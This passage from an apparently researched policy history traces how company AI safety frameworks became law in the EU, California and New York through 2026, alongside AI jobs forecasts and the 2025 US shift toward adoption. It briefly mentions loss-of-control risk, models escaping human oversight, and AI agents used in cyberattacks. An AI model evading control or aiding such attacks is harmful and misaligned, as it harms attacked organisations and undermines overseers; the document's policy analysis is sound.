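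Surveys of employers' plans still give mixed results. The Banque de France (2026) reported in May that euro area manufacturing and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect more employment growth. In another Banque de France survey, of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Both can be true, because the first result compares companies with one another, while the second is about the effect they expect AI itself to have. For example, growing companies may adopt AI sooner.

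It is too early to judge the totals in any of the forecasts made from 2023 to 2025, because their periods run to 2027 or later. AI had not caused widespread displacement by mid-2026, which fits the WEF's expectation that it would change more jobs than it removed. Amodei correctly identified entry-level office workers as the group at risk, but the losses so far are far smaller than he feared, and his forecast runs to 2030.

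The WEF's task scores did not account for age, so a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same occupation received the same exposure score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found a gap only for young workers. The consortium did consider junior staff separately and expected high levels of change in 37% of entry-level technology roles, but its figure for mid-level roles was slightly higher, at 40%.

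The training that 77% of employers planned was for their existing workforce, but the payroll data show no comparable gap for experienced employees. This training would not reach graduates who cannot find a job. Public courses and the consortium's free ones could reach them, but if companies want fewer beginners, more training may only increase competition for the remaining entry-level jobs.

### Whose language reached national plans

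By 2025, retraining was a standard part of government plans for AI. Britain announced a partnership with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM to give 7.5 million workers AI skills by 2030. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 also relied on skills and retraining. Neither included a tax on AI to support people who lost their jobs.

The match with the forums' language is weak evidence of influence, because retraining is an old idea. The United States passed a law in 1962 to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation. The OECD's AI principles of 2019 recommended training throughout working life, support for displaced workers and "social dialogue" (talks between employers, unions and governments). The WEF began campaigning for a "Reskilling Revolution" before the pandemic, but retraining was already established policy by then.

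The WEF had ways to get its proposals on jobs to governments. It intended its language models paper for a group of ministers and chief executives called the Jobs Consortium, and for national programmes that bring governments and companies together. Public bodies, including Bahrain's Economic Development Board, also helped carry out the 2025 survey, and Indonesia's planning ministry helped distribute it. But no known national plan takes a distinctive proposal from either publication.

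In the case of the company consortium, the clearest influence was that of governments on business. The consortium grew out of a task force on skills that the United States and the European Union had set up, and the US Department of Commerce contributed to its design. Cisco's chief executive had led the task force's work on training, so the company helped shape the request it later answered. Cisco also tied later training promises to government initiatives. On 5 March 2025, the day the European Commission presented its "Union of Skills", Cisco (2025) promised to train 1.5 million people in the European Union and described this goal as aligned with that policy. It later promised to train another million people in the United States under a White House pledge on AI education.

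International texts kept more of the ILO's approach. In 2024 the G7's labour ministers adopted an action plan on AI at work that covered social dialogue as well as skills. Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's director-general, cites the plan in *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence*, written for the G7's 2026 summit. In the plan's title, the ministers call for "human-centered" development. The ILO had used that term for its own approach to work since 2019, but the OECD applied it to AI the same year, so the term alone does not show where the G7 got it.

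The United States is the only country where the government's position on work clearly changed. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for workers to have "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", and asked officials to examine support for people displaced by AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the plan that followed kept training but dropped collective bargaining. This brought American policy closer to what the forums recommended, but the election is a simpler explanation for the change than anything the WEF or the consortium published. Trump's 2019 order on AI had already made training workers a principle of national policy.

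## From company safety policies to law, 2023 to 2026

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. No leading developer had published one before September 2023, but California has required them by law since January 2026.

### An idea from the evaluators

On 26 September 2023, ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a general design for company safety policies with five components. A developer following it states which capabilities its current safeguards could not handle, which safeguards it would need, and which tests would give early warning. The developer also commits to pause if capabilities pass that limit before the safeguards are ready, and lets outsiders check that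 it keeps its commitments.

In METR's example, if tests show that a model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer must reliably prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. If it cannot prevent the misuse, it may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing models with that ability until its security improves.

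METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer training on human feedback. In May 2023, before the Frontier Model Forum existed, Christiano and other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits had already proposed in a paper testing models for extreme risks and using the results to decide on training and release.

The first company policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect a week before METR published its design. The policy covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts AI models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

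METR hoped that the design would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found danger. Even then, a developer could continue if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, had tried everything else, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

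Critics worried that the policies would make continued scaling look safe. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggested renaming them "Conditional Pause Commitments". It quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, as saying that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with METR's ideal. A month after publication, METR added that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

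### From a British menu to the Seoul pledge

The idea reached governments almost immediately. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties, and pointed to Anthropic, a speech by British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator. The senator was presumably Scott Wiener, who had announced an outline of an AI safety bill that month and later wrote California's law.

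Five days before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) put "responsible capability scaling" first among nine processes for developers. Six of the others came from the commitments companies made to the White House in July. The government added two more: monitoring for misuse and auditing training data.

The British paper was more demanding than METR's outline in some respects. It recommended thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also advised companies to set lower warning thresholds, so that a model could not pass the most dangerous one before the safeguards were in place. It recommended that companies inform governments when a model reached a threshold and again before releasing it. But the government called the paper a "potential menu" and did not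 require companies to adopt anything in it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to adopt some of the safety practices previously offered as options. The signatories included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, as well as IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became "intolerable" unless the company reduced them.

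The British paper had advised companies to prepare for a pause, but in Seoul they went further and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. The Seoul pledge was less demanding than the paper on outside checks. The companies committed to internal and external red teaming for severe threats, but not to the independent audits the paper had suggested. Each company would explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped to assess its risks and check that it followed its framework. They did not promise to report incidents.

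Two passages in the Seoul text show where it came from. Its definition of frontier AI repeats the British definition almost exactly, including "match or exceed the capabilities present in", and so keeps part of the Frontier Model Forum's wording from July 2023. Its list of current best practices restates all eight White House commitments and repeats the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights" when describing safeguards. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, but neither they nor the companies are known to have published its drafting history.

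Earlier promises gave reason for caution. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries had agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, but until they did, each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable.

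### What the Frontier Model Forum added

The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, more than a year after METR's design and too late to be the source of the idea. Between April and August 2025, the Forum released technical reports on testing capabilities, setting thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors.

The reports could still affect what a threshold means in practice. A law can require a company to set a threshold for how much a model can help with biological weapons, but somebody has to decide which tests show that a model has reached it. The Forum's members have run such tests on their own models, while few regulators have run any. The members also benefit if the accepted method is one they already use.

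This work could gain a legal role under California's law, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Forum is an obvious place for companies to reach such a consensus. If officials accept its reports as evidence of one, the Forum may have more influence on how the law works than it had on the law's text.

### Lobbying over foundation models in Brussels

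The European Union, by contrast, was already writing a binding law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, barely covered general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for every provider of a foundation model. Negotiators then began discussing tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to the EU AI Act's planned rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first. Two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. In June he had also promoted an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Act would harm European competitiveness.

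American companies had lobbied earlier. Time magazine reported that OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, later argued that European start-ups had served the interests of the large American companies, citing the partnership Mistral and Microsoft announced in February 2024.

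This episode meets more of the tests of influence than any forum's publication does. The lobbying came before the governments changed their position, and O connected a company with his former colleagues. In December 2022 France, Germany and Italy had accepted a common position that would have extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI, but a year later they wanted self-regulation. They also had their own reasons, since each hoped for national champions that could compete with American companies.

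The three governments did not get what they asked for. The deal of 9 December 2023 made documentation compulsory for providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The deal kept a code of practice, but as a way to comply with binding duties instead of a replacement for them.

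### Who wrote the European code

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts. Providers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that these workshops gave the companies privileged access, while civil society groups had to compete for attention in much larger meetings.

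Critics objected most to the treatment of fundamental rights. The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks companies had to assess to those they could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected the threat to reliable information.

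Defenders of the narrower list answered that the code could only explain duties already in the Act, and that other European laws deal with discrimination and illegal content. They also thought companies would assess a few severe risks more thoroughly than a long list. The final version of 10 July 2025 names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must still look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which of these they treat as systemic.

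The safety chapter is structured like the Seoul pledge but is stricter in its details. A company must write a framework, define levels of risk and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's duties on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

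Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the law and, like any company that does not sign, has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

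### California's second attempt

Before turning to frameworks, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice.

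Their report appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, within weeks. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. A briefing from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls SB 1047 the stricter version.

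The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, which must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every developer above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

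The legislators acknowledged that they were building on company practice. In one finding, they wrote that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so reporting should be mandatory. This is an unusually clear route from voluntary commitments to a statute. But the California Legislature's official bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

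SB 53 defines catastrophe more broadly than the companies did. Anthropic's 2023 policy described it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Under SB 53, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model need only "materially contribute". Legislators also defined frontier models by the number of operations used in training, which a company can check before training starts. They dropped the definition that had passed from the Forum to the British government and Seoul.

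SB 53 does not forbid companies from releasing dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have, and it does not require outside testing. A company must describe its approach to using third parties and how far they were involved, so it could comply by reporting that nobody outside had tested the model. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise to pause becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also remove the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the commitment to pause training in its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* lists at version 3.1.

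Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and asked whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The European maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times as high.

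### New York starts stricter and moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version the legislature passed required companies to withhold any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. An earlier draft had also required outside audits.

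Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban on releasing risky models. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

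Much of the new text is California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding about voluntary frameworks, the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the definition of catastrophic risk. But New York did not copy everything:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. California asks only how the company "approaches" it.
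- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not 15 days.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the large developers pay its costs.
- The New York law has no counterpart to California's protections for whistleblowers.

Companies did not act as a bloc. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law. But a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to defeat Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors, in his campaign for Congress.

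### What each text kept

| Text | When a company must stop | Outside testing | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's design, September 2023 | When capabilities outrun safeguards | Outsiders can verify and criticise | Not a component | None |
| British paper, October 2023 | Prepare to pause at a preset threshold | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| Seoul pledge, May 2024 | If it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | External red teaming; no audits | None | None |
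| EU code, July 2025 | If it judges the risk unacceptable | Required, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Only if its own framework says so | Describe any use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Only if its own framework says so | Describe any use | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

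Legislators and, in Europe, the code's drafters introduced the penalties and deadlines. Evaluators made the duty to stop central in 2023, and sixteen companies accepted it in Seoul, but neither US state made it a general rule.

The changes between drafts are better evidence of industry influence than the shared vocabulary is. Both states considered a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, and both ended with laws close to what the leading developers already did. Companies publicly opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Newsom gave his own reasons, including that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and he had academic advice before he signed the bill's successor. Individual companies probably made the stricter versions harder to pass. There is no comparable evidence that the Frontier Model Forum or the World Economic Forum did so, although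 the existing frameworks gave the governors a milder alternative to sign.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026 and gives providers of models that were on the market before the duties began until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, but not the duties behind the safety chapter.

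SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in January 2027, so the public has had little official information about how the law is working. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The first report on incidents under that law is due a year later.

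Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Hochul signed New York's law eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

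Congress has not agreed on how to regulate AI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Congress still had no consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is now possible.

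### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Every text in this sequence deals with severe misuse, and most name cyberattacks. The WEF's recommendations of June 2023 left them out. CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Newsweek's "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks" reported on 5 December that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

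These reports support naming cyber misuse as a risk, but they don't show that the catastrophe the texts describe has happened. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

Most such attacks probably also fall outside the American laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, and if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A criminal who directs an AI agent against a hundred small companies meets neither condition. The European code is broader on this point because it covers models that make it easier for people to carry out large-scale attacks.

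Open models are harder for any framework to govern. Once attackers have downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor or withdraw their copies. Many cheap models also come from companies too small or too far behind the frontier to meet the American thresholds. Resold access is easier to control, because the developer still runs the model and can look for suspicious accounts. The British government had recommended such monitoring in October 2023, but the companies left it out of their list of current best practices at Seoul.

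## The turn from risk to adoption in 2025

By the time California and the European Union had settled their rules for frontier models, several national governments had become more interested in how quickly their economies could start using AI. The change was sharpest in the United States, where a new president withdrew the main federal AI policy on his first day in office. The WEF made a similar shift at about the same time.

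### A promise made in 2023

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 (The White House, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review all the actions agencies had taken under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

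At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, only weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump had promised to cancel it, according to The Washington Times (2024). The WEF's AI Governance Alliance did not publish its first papers until January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the Republican platform repeated the pledge in July 2024 and called the order "dangerous".

That rules out those papers as the source, but not business influence. Fortune also noted that the views of JD Vance, Trump's running mate, were shaped partly by his ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation. Investors who knew him personally could make their case to him without going through a forum.

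### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park with what Britain had called the AI Safety Summit. France used the Paris summit to announce investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Its short paragraph on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there. It adds no new commitments and doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. Work received more attention than at Bletchley, with a planned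 network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs and a reference to "social dialogue".

Fifty-eight countries signed in Paris, including China, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not. Of the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley declaration, 22 signed again. The other four that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

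In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the British government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address "harder questions around national security". However, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

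The Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give its reasons. CSIS cites reports that it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the point about diversity as widespread speculation. Vance's speech at least showed the government's general attitude. He told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). He added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator's *Read*).

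American business welcomed the speech. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in March, Richards (2025) called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" and noted that Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the Chamber was applauding a change the government had already announced. DW reported that President Emmanuel Macron also favoured cutting red tape, though he told the summit that regulation was still necessary for trust.

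### Ten thousand comments

The action plan that Trump had ordered offers an unusually good chance to test influence, because anyone can compare the public comments with the final plan. The White House invited comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025, released 10,068 of them in April, and published the plan on 23 July.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed the comments in two ways. They read 45 closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital firms and bodies, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and eleven from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. Then they had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the full set. For each comment the model recorded what kind of organisation had sent it and chose up to two of six outlooks:

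- "accelerationists", who want speed and little regulation
- "responsible AI advocates", who stress fairness and good procedure
- "open AI innovators", who want models and data to be freely available
- "safety advocates", who worry about catastrophic risks
- "public interest AI", which covers rights, consent and who benefits
- "national security hawks", who treat AI as a strategic asset

The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital, and 9,318 from "civil society".

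The last label, civil society, covers private individuals, charities and universities, but also state and local governments, every trade association, and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase whose main business is not technology. The US Chamber of Commerce therefore counts as civil society in the automated totals, so the totals are a poor way to compare business opinion with everyone else's.

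The coding has other limits, and it is less useful than the study's close reading. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave the same type of organisation about 99% of the time and the same outlook about 85% of the time, but this doesn't show that they classified the comments correctly. One of the discarded comments was that AI "has no place in the future of America". That is too vague to act on, but it is an opinion about policy, and leaving such comments out makes the public look less hostile than it was.

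### What each side asked for

Companies agreed that the United States should lead in AI, that the government should help build data centres and power supplies, and that 50 different sets of state rules would be a burden. Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted federal law to override state laws on AI. They disagreed on other issues. Microsoft and IBM presented trust as a condition for selling AI widely and favoured voluntary standards. Venture capital firms opposed regulation more strongly, and one of them, True Ventures, called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Meta and IBM defended open models, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on the weights of some powerful models.

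Anthropic was also the main company to ask for binding safety rules. It wanted the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute and to require developers to test their models if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a separate analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations and found that frontier developers as a group tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Several of the same companies had agreed to White House commitments on such evidence two years earlier.

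Advocacy groups and academics asked who AI would be safe for. Neither the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw state laws as a nuisance. The Leadership Conference wanted legally enforceable bias audits, and the Foundation wanted the public to have a say before agencies bought AI systems.

Individuals had a different concern. According to IFP, they sent about 93% of the comments, and about 95% of theirs were about copyright, often its effect on artists. Most were very short and negative.

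### Which requests appear in the plan

Carvão and colleagues published in June, before the plan existed, so they could not say whose requests it met. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The following summary draws on that comparison, the requests that Carvão and colleagues quote, and the plan's text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

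| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law to override state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI, venture capital | Partly: agencies should limit some funding to states with burdensome rules |
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | Amazon and many others | Yes |
| Support for open models | IBM, Meta, Cloudflare | Yes |
| Skills training | Amazon, Google, universities | Yes |
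| Tighter export controls on computing power | Anthropic | Yes |
| Mandatory tests for national security risks | Anthropic | Tests in partnership with developers, but no mandate |
| A centre for sharing information on AI security threats | True Ventures | Yes |
| Enforceable bias audits | Civil rights groups | No |
| Guidance on copyright | Nearly all individuals, many organisations | No |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | No |
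| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations, including some that favoured light regulation | No |

Companies were much more successful than their critics at getting their views into the plan. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used software to find the recurring topics in the comments and in the plan, and found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Individuals wrote more about AI's effects on life, and the plan reflected those concerns less. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which examined consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, also concluded that much of what citizens told officials never reached policy.

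A match between what companies requested and what the government did still does not prove influence. The government had committed to removing barriers in the January order, before it asked for comments, so the companies that requested light regulation were agreeing with a decision already made. Most of the "yes" rows are therefore weak evidence that companies changed the government's position.

The information-sharing centre looks like a better candidate. True Ventures asked for an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", and the plan orders the Department of Homeland Security to set up a body with that name. But other industries have had such centres since the 1990s, so several people could have thought of the name independently.

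State laws provide the strongest case. The January order did not mention them. Companies and their associations asked for federal preemption in March, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The White House supported the attempt, but it failed in the Senate. The plan then went about as far as the administration could without Congress. Free-market think tanks had already been promoting a moratorium, so companies were not the only possible source of the idea. Even so, the government took up this specific policy after industry had openly requested it. Those requesting it included the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce, both traditional Washington lobbies.

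Some of the plan came from neither side. The IAPP found that few organisations had complained about "woke AI", yet the plan bars the government from buying language models it considers ideologically biased. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Six months earlier, the WEF had ranked misinformation as the world's top short-term risk for the second year running, but the ranking had no obvious influence on American policy. The plan does address deepfakes used in sexual images and as faked evidence in court, but not those used in elections.

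The new administration kept more of the earlier work on frontier risk. Under the plan, the government should evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would do so through the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic had asked for something similar, but the institute had already begun such work under Biden.

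### The World Economic Forum changes its subject

In June 2024 the WEF's alliance still described its purpose as the responsible development of AI. It had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations, according to Li in *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. Two of its three working groups still dealt with safety and regulation. The regulation group had spent part of a meeting in May discussing gaps in existing laws and who should answer for AI's mistakes. It also proposed an international "sandbox" for testing rules.

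That work led to *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, a report the WEF published with Accenture in October 2024. It advises governments to apply existing laws and close the gaps in them, bring companies and other groups into governance, and build the capacity to deal with later changes in the technology. Starting from existing law is closer to what IBM recommended to the Senate in 2023 than to licensing, which the WEF's own earlier recommendations had left open as an option.

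It was the last report of its kind for some time. The alliance later replaced "Governance" in its name with "Global". The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name even for the June 2023 launch, and describes the aim as driving "the global adoption of AI" that is transparent and accountable. It lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, about 70% more members than in June 2024. Another Forum page, *AI Global Alliance*, lists over 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. The two pages may count different things or date from different months, but membership grew rapidly by either count.

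The alliance previously had three workstreams, two of them on safety and regulation. It now has seven, of which one covers regulation and another brings scientists and developers together on technical guardrails. The other five cover industry transformation, national competitiveness, "AI-first" companies, energy, and a scheme that recognises successful uses of AI.

The alliance's list of publications shows the same shift. The count below puts a title under risk if it is mainly about safeguards, evaluation or governance, and under adoption if it is mainly about business use, investment or competitiveness.

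| Year | Publications | Risk and governance | Adoption and competitiveness | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) | 1 |
| 2025 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 2 |
| 2026, to June | 7 | 0 | 5 (71%) | 2 |

The three risk titles from 2024 are the October report and two of the January briefing papers (the Presidio AI Framework and the paper on governance). The 2025 risk title is about evaluating and governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The mixed group includes a 2026 guide to the "trusted adoption" of agents and papers on energy and on data centres that serve foreign governments.

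There are so few publications that reclassifying one title changes the share by 14 to 20 percentage points. Titles are also a rough guide, since a paper on adoption can contain plenty of advice on safety. But even if every mixed title counted as risk, the risk share would still fall from four in five to three in five and then to two in seven. The count probably understates adoption in 2025, because the WEF lists a whole series on industries as one item.

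### Who moved first

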